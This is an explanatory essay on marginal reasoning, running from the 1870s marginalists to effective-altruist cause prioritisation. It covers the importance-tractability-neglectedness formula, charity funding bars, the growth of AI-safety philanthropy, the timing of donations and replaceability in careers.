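# Thinking at the margin in effective altruism and AI-safety resource allocation

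## What does thinking at the margin mean, and how does it rank causes?

Thinking at the margin means judging a choice by what one more unit of something adds, rather than by the total or the average. The unit could be a dollar, an hour, or a person. Economists worked the idea out in the 1870s to explain prices. Effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as they can, later made it a central rule for deciding which problems to fund or work on.

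The usual illustration is water and diamonds. People need water to live and can do without diamonds, so all the world's water is worth far more than all its diamonds. Yet a diamond costs far more than a litre of tap water. This puzzle baffled Adam Smith, according to Econlib, an economics reference site. Comparing the value of one more unit of each resolves it. Where water is plentiful, one more litre meets no pressing need, while diamonds are scarce enough that one more still fetches a high price. In the Atacama Desert, as the editor Comegna points out, an extra jug of water may decide whether someone lives, which makes it worth more than a diamond there.

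Three economists arrived at this answer separately: William Stanley Jevons in Britain and Carl Menger in Austria-Hungary, both in 1871, and Léon Walras, a Frenchman teaching in Lausanne, in 1874. In *The Marginal Revolution*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2026) calls this perhaps the formative event in the history of economic reasoning, but adds that "marginalism" covers several related ideas.

Jevons asked his readers to imagine a day's food divided into ten equal parts. A person who loses the last part hardly suffers, but one who loses a second part feels it distinctly, and one who loses most of the parts starves. Exchange depends on the utility of the last small addition, du/dx, where u is the total utility of a quantity x. Jevons called this the "final degree of utility". It is close to zero for water, even though water's total utility is close to infinite.

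Menger reached the idea of marginal value without calculus. Suppose someone has ten uses for a good, ranked in importance from 10 down to 1, but owns only seven units. The seven units cover the uses ranked 10 to 4. If the owner loses any one unit, they will give up the use ranked 4, so each unit is worth 4, even the one keeping them alive. With five units, each would be worth 6, and a single unit would be worth 10.

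In *Économique et Mécanique*, Walras (1909) defined *rareté* as the intensity of the last want satisfied. In equilibrium, the ratio of two goods' *raretés* equals the ratio of their prices. The dictionary entry *Walras, Léon (1834–1910)* (2020) recounts that he insisted on publishing the first half of his book in 1874, before he had finished the second, because he had learned of Jevons's similar theory in May of that year.

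This reasoning leads to a rule for dividing resources, the rule of equalising margins, which is older than all three. In 1854 Hermann Heinrich Gossen, a retired Prussian official, wrote that people should spread their resources so that the last unit of each good is equally useful to them. Almost nobody read him. Jevons first heard of the book in 1878 and conceded that Gossen had anticipated him. Jevons's own version uses a stock of barley that can be made into bread or beer. If the last sack does more good as bread than as beer, a sack should be moved from beer to bread, and so on until the last sack does equal good in both. Jevons also recognised an exception. If one use beats the others even for the last sack, the whole stock should go to that use.

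The idea is now standard in a first economics course. "Rational people think at the margin" is the third of the ten principles in N. Gregory Mankiw's textbook, and it remains in the 2024 edition, which the SNHU Academic Resource Center's *Ten Principles of Economics* summarises. Mankiw's decision rule is to act if and only if the marginal benefit exceeds the marginal cost, which Emptywheel's blog post *Mankiw’s Principles of Economics Part 3* quotes in order to criticise. Cowen and Alex Tabarrok make "Thinking on the Margin" the fourth big idea of their textbook. Since August 2003 they have written a daily blog called Marginal Revolution, a name that the economist Galiani notes refers to the events of the 1870s. Not every economist thinks the principle deserves such prominence. In *Mankiw 9th Edn Chapter 1*, Hill accepts that it is useful for deciding on another cup of coffee, but says that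 this is a small choice made with good information and that many decisions are nothing like it. Choosing between charitable causes is one of those harder decisions.

### Marginal and average value

A donor is in much the same position as the owner of the barley. The movement's introductory page *EA Concept* begins with the example of water and diamonds, then turns to GiveWell, which recommends charities. GiveWell wants to know how much good the next donation to a charity will do, which may differ a lot from how much the average past donation did.

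Let R be the resources already going into a problem and B(R) the total good that results. The graph of B(R) is called the returns curve. The average value of the resources is B(R)/R. The marginal value is the slope of the curve at R, written B′(R), which is approximately the good that one more dollar would do. Returns diminish when the slope falls as R grows. If they diminish from the first dollar onwards, and spending nothing does no good, then the marginal value is always below the average, because each new dollar does less good than the ones before it.

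Effective Altruism Concepts, a reference site on the movement's ideas, gives an example in which a thousand people work in an area and have produced an average of 10 units of good each, but the next person to join can expect to produce only 5. The average after that person joins is still about 9.995, so anyone who used it to estimate their own contribution would overestimate by a factor of two. If people in a second area have averaged 8 units each and the next person would produce 7, the second area is the better one to join despite its lower average.

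The problem that deserves the most resources overall may not be the one that most deserves the next dollar, because it may already have most of what it can use well. So even if AI safety matters more than malaria, a donor can't decide where to give from that alone, because the comparison is about the total resources each problem deserves.

Equalising margins works differently for large and small givers. Someone who controls a big share of the money going into two fields will flatten the curve in whichever field they favour, so they should move money between the two until the slopes match. Someone with a thousand dollars barely changes either slope, so the barley exception applies and the whole sum should go wherever the slope is steepest, at least if doing the most good is their only aim.

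### The importance-tractability-neglectedness formula

The trouble is that nobody can look up the slope of a returns curve for "climate change" or "pandemics". Effective altruists usually approach it through three factors: how much is at stake (importance), how readily the problem yields to effort (tractability), and how few resources it already receives (neglectedness). Holden Karnofsky developed the scheme around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, which later became Open Philanthropy, as the EA Forum's *ITN framework* page recounts. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, turned it into a formula in late 2014, and 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, adopted that version:

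good done / extra dollar = (good done / % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved / % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources / extra dollar)

The three brackets are importance, tractability and neglectedness, in that order. "% of problem solved" and "% increase in resources" each appear once on the top and once on the bottom, so they cancel, leaving good done per extra dollar, which is marginal value.

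To illustrate the formula with invented numbers, suppose that solving a problem completely would be worth 1 million units of good, so each 1% is worth 10,000. The field spends $20 million a year, and 10% more money would solve another 0.5% of the problem. Tractability is then 0.05, since each 1% of extra resources solves 0.05% of the problem. One dollar increases the field's resources by 0.000005%. Multiplying 10,000 by 0.05 by 0.000005 gives 0.0025 units of good per dollar. A direct calculation gives the same answer, since an extra $2 million solves 0.5% of the problem, worth 5,000 units, and 5,000 divided by 2 million is 0.0025.

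How much neglectedness matters depends on the shape of the curve. Most users of the formula assume a logarithmic curve, B(R) = k ln R, where k is a constant that reflects the size and difficulty of the problem. On this curve, every doubling of resources does the same amount of good, so going from $10 million to $20 million achieves as much as going from $1 billion to $2 billion, at a hundredth of the cost. The slope is k/R, which is inversely proportional to the money already there.

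Take two fields with the same k, one spending $10 million and the other $1 billion, and give each another $1 million. In the small field the gain is k ln(11/10), or about 0.0953k. In the large one it is k ln(1,001/1,000), or about 0.0010k. The same gift does roughly 95 times as much good in the small field. (The ratio is 95 and not 100 because $1 million is a tenth of the small field's budget, enough to push it some way down its own curve.)

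A real example is climate change versus AI safety, the work of preventing catastrophic harm from advanced AI systems. The largest philanthropic funder of AI safety is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Its October 2025 article *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* put philanthropic spending on climate at about $9–15 billion in 2023 and estimated that this was about 20 times the philanthropic spending on AI safety in 2024, which implies very roughly $450–750 million for AI safety. If both fields had the same logarithmic curve, the next dollar would do about 20 times as much good in AI safety.

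The estimate of 20 is rough. Its two figures come from different years, and AI-safety funding has grown several-fold since 2024, so the gap has probably narrowed. It also counts only philanthropy, although neglectedness depends on all the resources a problem receives, including government and company spending. And the article was an appeal for new donors to AI safety. These caveats don't make the estimate wrong for its date.

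### The dispute over neglectedness

Many people in the movement think the formula gives neglectedness too much weight. Their main complaint is that the amount already spent shows where a field is on its returns curve, but not how steep the curve is there. In the earlier example of two fields with $10 million and $1 billion, extra money does about 95 times as much good in the smaller field if returns are logarithmic, and about 10 times as much if good done grows with the square root of spending. If returns are constant, it does the same good in both, and neglectedness makes no difference. Clearing a yard full of rubbish is close to the constant case, because each truckload costs about the same to haul away however many have already gone.

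The formula still holds. In the square-root case, the larger field's tractability is ten times higher, which cancels most of its disadvantage in neglectedness. People go wrong when they consider neglectedness on its own, as when they dismiss climate change because it isn't very neglected. William MacAskill, Teruji Thomas and Aron Vallinder have proposed replacing neglectedness with "leverage", a factor for how existing work affects the value of more work. According to the EA Forum page, that version also covers constant and increasing returns, while the original suits diminishing returns, especially logarithmic ones.

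Counting the money spent on a problem can also mislead. Some of the spending cancels out. Climate campaigners who promote nuclear power work against those who oppose it, but both add to the total and make the field look more crowded. A field with plenty of money can also neglect some of the problems within it. By one critic's count in 2017, only four of the 76 British animal charities listed on Wikipedia focused on factory farming. The boundaries of a "problem" are also loose. If helping one poor person whom nobody is helping counts as a cause, that cause has no resources and is therefore infinitely neglected, yet helping that person does no more good per dollar than helping anyone equally poor. The formula also breaks down at zero resources, because a percentage increase on nothing is undefined.

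Other critics would drop the three factors and estimate marginal value directly. They point out that the terms cancel, leaving only the good done per extra dollar. Anyone who knows how much good a 10% increase in a field's funding would do can divide that by the number of dollars in the increase.

Defenders answer that the pieces are easier to guess than the whole. Hardly anyone could say what $1,000 does for AI safety. It is slightly less difficult to estimate how good it would be to solve the problem, how much progress doubling the field would bring, and how much the field spends now, and a reader can check each estimate separately. Critics reply that estimating the effect of doubling the field still requires some idea of what a solution would cost. That seems right, and it suggests using the formula to decide which causes deserve a closer look. Direct estimates are better once there are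 projects with budgets and plans to compare.

Thomas Kwa argued in 2022 that tractability usually doesn't differ enough between causes to swamp the other factors. He imagines someone who grants that cause A is 300 times larger than cause B but suggests that A might be 100 times less tractable. That would cut A's lead to a factor of three and leave B with a claim to a good share of the money. Kwa thinks this is a much stronger claim than it sounds. His baseline is a problem that has a 10% chance of being solved if its resources double. A problem ten times more tractable would be almost certain to be solved by one doubling, and important problems that easy rarely stay unsolved. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources, to reach the same 10% chance. Most problems that can be solved at all should be more tractable than that, so most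 problems worth considering lie within a factor of ten of the baseline on either side, a total range of 100. By comparison, scale spans eight orders of magnitude in 80,000 Hours' scoring, and neglectedness spans six.

The argument assumes roughly logarithmic returns, which the critics dispute. There is a reasonable case for that assumption when little is known about a problem. Suppose a problem is solved once total spending passes some threshold, and nobody knows whether the threshold is $1 million or $10 billion. If every order of magnitude is equally likely, each doubling of spending has the same chance of crossing the threshold, so expected returns are logarithmic. This assumption represents ignorance, and it should be replaced when more is known about the problem. When COVID-19 appeared, spending on a vaccine was close to zero, but it was clear that going from $1 million to $2 million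 would not get a vaccine to billions of people, whereas going from $100 billion to $200 billion might.

Kwa also excludes problems that may be impossible in principle and problems that nobody knows how to attack. He gives teleportation as an example of both. These exclusions matter because a field can be empty for either reason. One person who looked into adaptation to extreme heat as a cause for donors found it extremely neglected, but gave up on it after finding no organisations that did the work.

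Even if Kwa is right, a 100-fold range in tractability is wide enough to offset the 20-fold gap between climate and AI-safety philanthropy. A donor who believed that climate work was 20 times more tractable would be within Kwa's limits and could treat the two causes as equal, importance aside. No difference in tractability within that range could offset a thousandfold funding gap.

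## What does the next donated dollar buy?

Even when a charity runs an excellent programme, a donor has to know whether more money will lead to more of it. GiveWell calls this the question of "room for more funding", and complained in *An essential question that no one is asking charities* (2009) that it had found almost no useful discussion of the question.

One of its examples was Smile Train, a charity that pays for operations on children with cleft lips and palates. Charts on the charity's website implied that an operation cost $250 and that a $250 gift would pay for one more. In *Smile Train* (2009), GiveWell examined the charity's accounts and found total spending of about $85 million for 90,000 to 95,000 operations, or roughly $900 each. Less than half of the money directly funded operations. The post's author had asked in 2006 why the rest didn't go to $250 operations too, and was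 told there was a shortage of doctors. So neither figure shows what the next $900 buys. It may buy no extra operations, and GiveWell expected it to fund grants to other cleft charities, general education about clefts and similar work.

Some of Smile Train's donors disputed this, and one insisted that raising more money meant helping more children. But Smile Train later tried to give large unrestricted grants to Operation Smile, a rival it had harshly criticised. GiveWell found the grants hard to explain unless Smile Train's core programme could not use more money. Smile Train's president also conceded that Somalia and Haiti had too few surgeons to meet the need.

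GiveWell points out that donors can't solve the problem by earmarking their gifts. If someone gives $10,000 for surgery only, the charity can move $10,000 of its unrestricted money from surgery to something else, and the number of operations stays the same. GiveWell instead began asking charities what they would do at several levels of total funding. *VillageReach's answer to the "room for more funding" question* called the charity's reply close to ideal because it set out planned activities and results at each level of revenue. In late 2009, VillageReach had room for several million dollars over six years, but by early 2011 it had room for only about $1.4 million more.

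A list like VillageReach's is a rough returns curve. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Room for more funding* summarises a 2017 argument by Max Dalton and Owen Cotton-Barratt that returns curves are generally clearer than "funding gaps". Returns usually diminish smoothly, so where a gap ends is a matter of definition, yet the term suggests that money is valuable up to some figure and nearly worthless after it.

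Spending often comes in lumps. A charity that needs $100,000 for a minimum order of bed nets can do little with the first $50,000. But donors rarely know how much a charity will raise by the end of the year, so any gift might complete the order, and expected returns are smoother than actual ones. Even a charity that can't expand can put the money in reserve, which frees next year's donors to give elsewhere.

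### Funding bars

A funder with many possible grants can estimate the value of its next dollar by ranking them. It orders the grants by good done per dollar and funds them from the top down until the money runs out. The score of the last grant funded is the funding bar. Suppose a funder has $3 million and five possible grants of $1 million each, which score 20, 12, 9, 7 and 5. It funds the first three. Their average score is almost 14, but the bar is 9, and another million would fund the grant that scores 7.

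GiveWell sets its funding bar in advance, at a level where it expects to be able to fund every programme it finds above the bar. It compares programmes with a benchmark, the good done by giving cash to people who live on $2.15 a day, counting only the gain in their consumption. GiveWell (2026) defines one unit of value as doubling such a person's consumption and estimates that a dollar at the benchmark produces about 0.003 units. A unit therefore costs about $333 at the benchmark, $42 at a bar of 8 times the benchmark and $56 at 6 times.

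GiveWell's bar was 8x in its November 2025 update and 6x by May 2026. In *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026), GiveWell estimated that lowering the bar might allow about $90 million in grants that it would not otherwise have made in 2026. A dollar granted at the new bar does three-quarters as much good as one granted at the old bar.

The $90 million is a small part of GiveWell's growth. GiveWell committed $418 million in 2025 and expected to approach or exceed $1 billion in 2026, so most of the increase should come from grants that would have passed the old bar. Its research team has grown from 38 people to 79 in two years and now looks for bigger grants. A funder that finds more good projects can spend more without a large drop in the return on its last dollar, because its whole returns curve shifts outward.

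GiveWell calls its own estimates extremely rough. It recently concluded that cash transfers from the charity GiveDirectly do three to four times as much good as it had thought, or 3x to 4x the benchmark. On that estimate, a programme at the 6x bar does only one and a half to two times as much good per dollar as handing out cash.

### Equalising margins with GiveWell

Coefficient Giving funds many of GiveWell's recommendations and also makes its own global health grants, so it must decide how to divide large sums between the two. To compare the last dollar spent on each, it uses a common unit, 1x, which is the good done by giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. At 1,000x, a dollar does 1,000 times as much good, which Coefficient equates to saving a year of healthy life for $100. At 2,000x, a healthy year costs $50.

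*Allocating $175M to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2026* (2025) explains how Coefficient set a new conversion factor that year by comparing its estimates with GiveWell's for a fresh sample of both organisations' grants. Coefficient's estimates averaged 1.11 times GiveWell's for GiveWell's grants, but were roughly three times GiveWell's for Coefficient's own. Many of Coefficient's grants fund policy work or scientific research, where a few big successes have to make up for many failures, and GiveWell is more sceptical about such bets. Coefficient gave the two teams equal weight and settled on a factor of 1.6, up from 1.18 in 2022.

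Coefficient doesn't show the arithmetic, but averaging the two discounts gives the same answer. For GiveWell's grants, GiveWell's estimates were about 90% of Coefficient's, and for Coefficient's grants, they were about 33%. The mean is about 62%, and 1 divided by 0.62 is about 1.6. Coefficient also values health more highly relative to income than GiveWell does. With both adjustments, 9x in GiveWell's units is about 2,000x in Coefficient's.

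In July 2026 Coefficient halved its bar to about 1,000x, or 4.5x in GiveWell's units, and raised its 2026 allocation to GiveWell from $175 million to $1 billion. *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) gives equalising the two bars as the main reason for choosing GiveWell. GiveWell's bar was still 6x, so moving a dollar from Coefficient's margin to GiveWell's would do a third more good. Coefficient said that GiveWell might lower its bar further as the money arrived. If it didn't, Coefficient would consider raising its own bar or sending GiveWell more.

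The gap between the bars depends heavily on the conversion factor of 1.6. Someone who trusted only Coefficient's researchers would use 1.11, which makes Coefficient's new bar worth about 6.5x in GiveWell's units, slightly above GiveWell's own bar. Trusting only GiveWell's researchers would mean using 3, which lowers the result to about 2.4x and implies that Coefficient should move far more money to GiveWell. The claim that the margins are roughly equal therefore depends on a compromise between two very different estimates.

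Coefficient also thinks GiveWell's returns curve is flatter than its own, partly because programmes that deliver nets and vaccines are easier to expand than research or advocacy. *Pareto-Distributed Opportunities Imply Isoelastic Utility* says that in 2021 Open Philanthropy modelled GiveWell's returns with an exponent of 0.375, so marginal value is proportional to 1/R^0.375, where R is the amount spent. Halving the bar then multiplies the amount worth spending by more than six, compared with two on a logarithmic curve, where the exponent is 1. This helps explain why Coefficient's GiveWell allocation changes so much when its bar changes.

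### The Long-Term Future Fund

The Long-Term Future Fund makes small grants to reduce the risk of global catastrophes, many of them to individuals who work on AI safety. In August 2023, it showed donors what their next dollar would buy. Its managers scored applications from -5 to +5 and approved those whose average score passed a threshold. To see what different budgets would fund, the staff ranked six months of applications by score and added up their costs, starting with the highest-scoring. They then wrote fictional examples that blended details from real applications.

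| Raised over six months | Bar | Example of what the fund might add |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | above 2.9 | A year's stipend for a highly recommended computer science graduate to look for new ways in which advanced models fail ($55,000) |
| $1 million | above 2.9 | Four months for a physics PhD student to move into AI safety ($7,500) |
| $5 million | 2.5 | A Spanish translation of a blog series about the importance of this century ($15,000) |
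| $7.5 million | 2.0 | Communications training for staff at like-minded organisations ($58,000) |
| $10 million | lower than ever before | Travel to present an alignment paper that the managers don't think especially valuable ($2,000) |

The bar was 2.0 until November 2022, 2.5 until July 2023, and 2.9 when the fund published the exercise. The first increase came in the same month as the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founders had become major donors to effective altruism. The fund attributed the higher bar to unusually low donations and an unusually large number of good applications.

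The scores are only a rough guide to the curve. Managers score carefully near the bar because they only need to know whether an application passes, and they don't try to measure how far the best grants exceed it. The staff also assumed that extra money would not attract better applicants.

The Long-Term Future Fund made 263 grants worth about $9.1 million in the year to March 2023. By one 2026 estimate, it now gives about $3 million a year, has one full-time employee, and is going through a transition that may delay grants. The fund's later list of borderline applications included $60,000 for six months of research on detecting deception in language models and $175,000 for three years of a PhD on predicting AI behaviour. The fund gave no score for the bar in that list, so the 2.9 figure from 2023 is not a guide to what it would reject today.

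### AI safety since 2024

The rest of the field has grown a lot. Coefficient committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026, according to *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). It committed $352 million in August 2026. Its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

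Other funders are growing too. Rough figures for the main philanthropic funders add up to about $550 million in 2025 and $1.8 billion in 2026, though some are guesses and some overlap. Longview Philanthropy, a donor adviser, and the OpenAI Foundation account for about a third of the 2026 total. If climate philanthropy has stayed at its 2023 level of $9–15 billion, the gap between the two fields has shrunk from twentyfold to between fivefold and eightfold.

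On a logarithmic curve, the next dollar's value is k/R. If the field had grown at the same rate as Coefficient's commitments, R would be about six times its 2024 level, and the next dollar would do about a sixth as much good as it did then. The broader totals imply that the next dollar's value has fallen by about two-thirds since 2025. Whether AI safety is still the best place for a dollar depends on what that dollar would do elsewhere today.

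The calculation also assumes that k has stayed the same, and Coefficient has reasons to think it has risen. It believes that transformative AI may arrive within a few years, which makes progress now more valuable than progress later. It also says that it keeps finding projects worth backing and that its main constraint is staff time. Its technical safety team's grants grew from $40 million in 2024 to over $140 million in 2025, and one of the team's grantmakers judged that the good done per dollar had stayed about the same. That judgment is some evidence against steeply diminishing returns, though the grantmaker was assessing their own team's grants.

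For the next dollar to do as much good as it did in 2024, k would have to be six times as high as it was then. That would be the case if urgency had doubled the value of the work and better projects had tripled it, but Coefficient doesn't quantify either effect. A sixfold increase seems unlikely, so the next dollar probably does less good than it did in 2024, but more than a sixth as much.

### Giving now or later

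If a field will soon have much more money, a donor should consider giving before it arrives. Jeff Kaufman's *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (2025) makes this case because many employees of the AI company Anthropic sympathise with effective altruism and might soon be rich. He imagines a charity that will receive $1 million from others this year and $10 million next year, and a donor with $200,000 who could split the money evenly between the two years or give it all now. The second $100,000 would add 9% to the charity's funding if given this year, but only 1% if given next year.

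That $100,000 does almost nine times as much good now as it would next year on a logarithmic curve, and about three times as much on a square-root curve. If the windfall never comes and others give $1 million next year too, the donor would have done slightly better to split the money. With logarithmic returns, the loss in that case is about a ninth of the gain if the windfall arrives, so giving early is better if the windfall has more than about a 10% chance of arriving.

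It now looks much more likely than that. When Kaufman wrote, people betting on a forecasting site expected Anthropic to float around June 2027, and he used a valuation of $300 billion. Anthropic priced its shares on 18 November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion (Canelakes 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). Its seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares. That pledge was worth nearly $80 billion in October (Sataua 2026, *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*) and $112 billion at the flotation price. If 1% of that $112 billion went to AI safety each year, it would add about 60% to the field's 2026 total.

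But Anthropic describes the pledges in its filing as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not decided on timing, amounts or recipients. They may have to wait up to a year to sell most of their shares, and many employees can't sell or give away most of theirs until spring 2027 (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). The company has also put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund, which was worth about $74 billion on 23 November, but has announced no timetable for spending it. The value of the pledges and the fund depends on the share price, which opened at $111.50 and closed at $87.64 two trading days later.

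Kaufman's advice to give early was right by Coefficient's own estimates, even before most of Anthropic's money could move. Coefficient's global health bar was about 2,000x in December 2025, when Kaufman was writing, and half that by July, so a marginal dollar did twice as much good in December. Coefficient halved the bar mainly because it expected more money later, from Good Ventures and others. A small donor would gain nothing by giving early if Coefficient and GiveWell had equalised margins between years, as they could and as they do between programmes, but in December they had not.

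The case for giving early is weaker for a donor deciding in December 2026, because Coefficient now brings spending forward to fill gaps while there is less competition and to give charities time to grow. A small donor still gains from giving early if even more money arrives in 2027 and 2028.

The other reply is that people have relied on promised money before. In 2022 FTX's charitable arm, the Future Fund, brought a surge of money into AI safety, and people left well-paid jobs to start safety organisations. The money was gone within months. Funding fell back to roughly its earlier level, but many more people were competing for it, so funders became more selective. One person who remembers the episode guesses that perhaps hundreds made costly career decisions they came to regret.

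Anthropic is a listed company with a large business, so the comparison is limited. Still, Coefficient warns that the money it is counting on may never arrive. If it doesn't, a donor who gave a year early will lose little, but a person who has given up a career, or a charity that has doubled its staff, will lose much more. Early gifts are partly meant to encourage that kind of growth.

### Research and political advocacy

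The new money may also fail to reach part of the field. Some people who follow AI safety funding argue that research is well funded but political advocacy is not, so individual donors should switch to advocacy. Because Good Ventures is a private foundation, American law bars it from funding political campaigns and leaves it little freedom to fund lobbying. Another billion from Coefficient would therefore greatly reduce the return on further research funding but barely change the return on lobbying. Individuals can fund both campaigns and lobbying, which is one reason an outside donor's gift might do more good than Good Ventures' last dollar.

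Advocacy does have some large backers. Anthropic's gifts to Public First Action, a cross-party campaign for AI safeguards, have reached $40 million in 2026, according to Canelakes. That is only about 2% of the philanthropic total for AI safety, but a small advocacy field may not need much more. The legal limits are good evidence that advocacy gets less money than research, but they don't show that its next dollar does more good. A ranked list of unfunded advocacy projects, like the one the Long-Term Future Fund made in 2023, would be better evidence.

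## What difference does one more person make?

A person who takes a job may only be doing what someone else would have done in it. In *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (80,000 Hours, 2015), Benjamin Todd returned to an example from the organisation's early days. A surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations has a counterfactual impact of fewer than 100 lives saved, because if the surgeon had chosen another career, the hospital would probably have hired someone else, who would have done many of the same operations. The EA Forum page on replaceability applies the same reasoning to donors, since someone else might have filled a charity's funding gap.

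80,000 Hours used the argument partly to support "earning to give", taking a well-paid job to donate. Few people give away 30% of their income, so whoever would otherwise have taken the job would probably not have donated the money.

Todd still accepted the argument in 2015 but thought people were misusing it. Some used it to excuse harmful jobs, and others to dismiss jobs at good charities, because someone else would do the same work anyway. Both conclusions require a nearly perfect replacement, but employers struggle to fill skilled posts, so often there is no replacement at all. Even when there is one, the person who gets the offer is usually the better candidate. Todd added that most non-consequentialist moral theories, which don't judge acts by their results alone, forbid shooting someone even if a hitman is about to do it. 80,000 Hours apologised for sometimes presenting a misleadingly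 simple version of the argument, which may have put people off jobs at high-impact organisations, including its own.

Its advice has changed little since. It suggests asking employers what they would do if they couldn't hire you, or focusing instead on how well you fit the job, how much the organisation's work matters and what you would learn. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, updated 2024) says replaceability is usually too hard to model to be an important factor. But you can use even a rough model to work out which facts are worth finding out.

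Suppose you would do 100 units of good in a job and the next candidate would do 90. If the employer would certainly have hired that candidate, you add 10 units. If there is a 30% chance that the job would have stayed empty, you add 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 100, or 37. For any chance p of an empty job, you add 10 + 90p. Each increase of ten percentage points in p adds 9 units, almost as much as your 10-unit advantage over the other candidate.

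In the 70% of cases where the candidate you displaced would have had your job, she is now free to work elsewhere. If she does 60 units of work that nobody else would have done at another charity, that adds 0.7 × 60, or 42, and your total rises from 37 to 79. If that charity would otherwise have hired someone who does 50, she adds only 10 there, which adds 0.7 × 10, or 7, and your total is 44. If she leaves for work that does no particular good, your total stays at 37.

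The chain can continue, as in *Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values*, where one new software developer lets three charities in turn hire someone slightly better. The field's gain depends mostly on where the chain ends. The field gains only the differences in skill if the chain ends with someone leaving the field, but it gains a worker if the chain ends in a post that would have stayed empty. If everyone in the chain were equally able, you would add the value of that last post, whichever job you took. Menger's reasoning about a stock of goods gives the same result, because one more unit goes to the most important use not yet covered.

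The choice also depends on what you would add elsewhere. If your other offer would add 50 units, this job is better if its total is 79 and worse if its total is 44.

### Money or people

How often posts stay empty is part of a long dispute over whether effective altruism is funding-constrained (held back mainly by a lack of money) or talent-constrained (held back mainly by a lack of suitable people). Effective Altruism Concepts treats these as the ends of a spectrum. At the talent-constrained extreme, suppose that every project needs one researcher and $200,000. A field with 100 researchers and $30 million has money for 150 projects but people for only 100. Because researchers are the scarce input, adding one makes another project possible and so has a higher marginal value than adding $200,000, which would fund no extra projects.

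Money can usually make up partly for missing people, so the effect is smaller. Suppose the good done is proportional to √(M × L), where M is money and L is the number of people. If money grows sixfold and the number of people stays the same, one more person becomes about 2.4 times as valuable, and one more dollar becomes about 60% less valuable.

The scarcer input has shifted from money to talent. In 80,000 Hours' *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs*, Todd recalls that around 2012 there were many interested people but little money, and that his organisation paid salaries of about £15,000. By 2015, 80,000 Hours thought that talent was the tighter constraint. In its *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017), leaders reported significant gaps, and 80,000 Hours (2018) found little change a year later. The 2018 ratings,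 as Giving Compass summarises them, were 2.8 out of 4 for talent constraints and 1.5 out of 4 for funding constraints. Organisations typically said they would give up more than $1 million in donations to get the right senior person three years earlier, and several hundred thousand dollars for a junior one. According to the blogger agent18, the 2019 ratings were 3 out of 5 for talent and 1 out of 5 for funding, but the scales differ, so the figures don't show a trend.

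Many people who read these results had applied to the same organisations and been rejected. An organisation could be short of "talent" and still turn away hundreds of able graduates, because it needed particular skills. In 2018 leaders most wanted operations staff, managers and generalist researchers for their own organisations, and thought the wider community also lacked policy experts and machine-learning specialists. Todd's interview gives another reason. Biomedical researchers told 80,000 Hours that the best scientists often produce far more than others for much the same pay, so a lab gains a great deal from hiring one more of them but little from hiring an average applicant.

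Money became scarce again after FTX collapsed in 2022. In October 2025, Open Philanthropy still described efforts to reduce AI risks as "profoundly underfunded". By spring 2026, renamed Coefficient Giving, it was telling job applicants that "our biggest bottleneck is people, not funding" (Coefficient Giving (2026)). It had a reason to stress a different shortage each time, because the first appeal was aimed at donors and the second at applicants. Both shortages can be real, since some advocacy groups need money that Coefficient can't legally give them. But Coefficient's budget has grown so much that people are probably the scarcer input for the work it can fund. It now encourages its grantees to offer higher salaries. If better pay fills their posts, then a lack of money caused part of the talent shortage.

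### Grantmakers

The best recent evidence of a shortage of people comes from grantmaking. Coefficient's technical AI safety team more than tripled its grants in 2025 while tripling its staff, and it says it did no less good per dollar. But a funder that plans to spend more will also hire more, so the new staff may not have caused the whole increase. The figures also cover only one of Coefficient's teams.

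Still, there seems to have been a high chance that a post would stay empty. When one grantmaker on the team got his offer, he learned that no other candidate was left. He also did more than sort applications. A researcher asked him for $10,000 of computing power, and after several conversations he made a $1 million grant that led to Theorem, a company that works on proving software correct.

In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Luke Muehlhauser (2026) estimated that a new grantmaker at Coefficient would move more than $30 million in their first year. Without that person, he wrote, the money would usually sit in an account for another year. The gain is therefore the value of spending the money sooner, which is less than the money itself. If a year's delay loses a fifth of the money's value (an invented figure), then moving $30 million a year earlier is worth about $6 million,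 which is still far more than most people could ever donate.

On 17 May 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander replied that he could name five organisations that could each absorb another $10 million, including MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, and METR, which tests AI models. He asked why they weren't fully funded if money was available and only needed someone to direct it. He offered the list as a quick illustration, and another reader pointed out that Coefficient had funded almost all of them, mostly within the past year.

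Muehlhauser gave four reasons why a good organisation can still have a funding gap:

- It may want money from funders other than Coefficient, which is harder to find.
- Its extra projects may do some good but fall below Coefficient's funding bar.
- It may only recently have become able to use more, and Coefficient can't recheck every grantee every few months.
- It may be waiting for a grantmaker to have time for it.

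More grantmakers would shorten the wait and allow more frequent checks. They wouldn't help plans that fall below the funding bar, and they would do little for an organisation that needs different donors. So a list of funding gaps doesn't show whether grantmakers are scarce.

Alexander also asked why Coefficient couldn't copy the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which brings in temporary grantmakers who study the field for a month or two and then distribute millions. Muehlhauser answered that most of his new staff's time would go into finding gaps in the field, designing organisations to fill them and recruiting founders, which takes much longer than judging applications. That is a fair answer, but it supports only the narrower claim that Coefficient mainly lacks people who can create good projects. Temporary grantmakers might well handle more of the ordinary grants.

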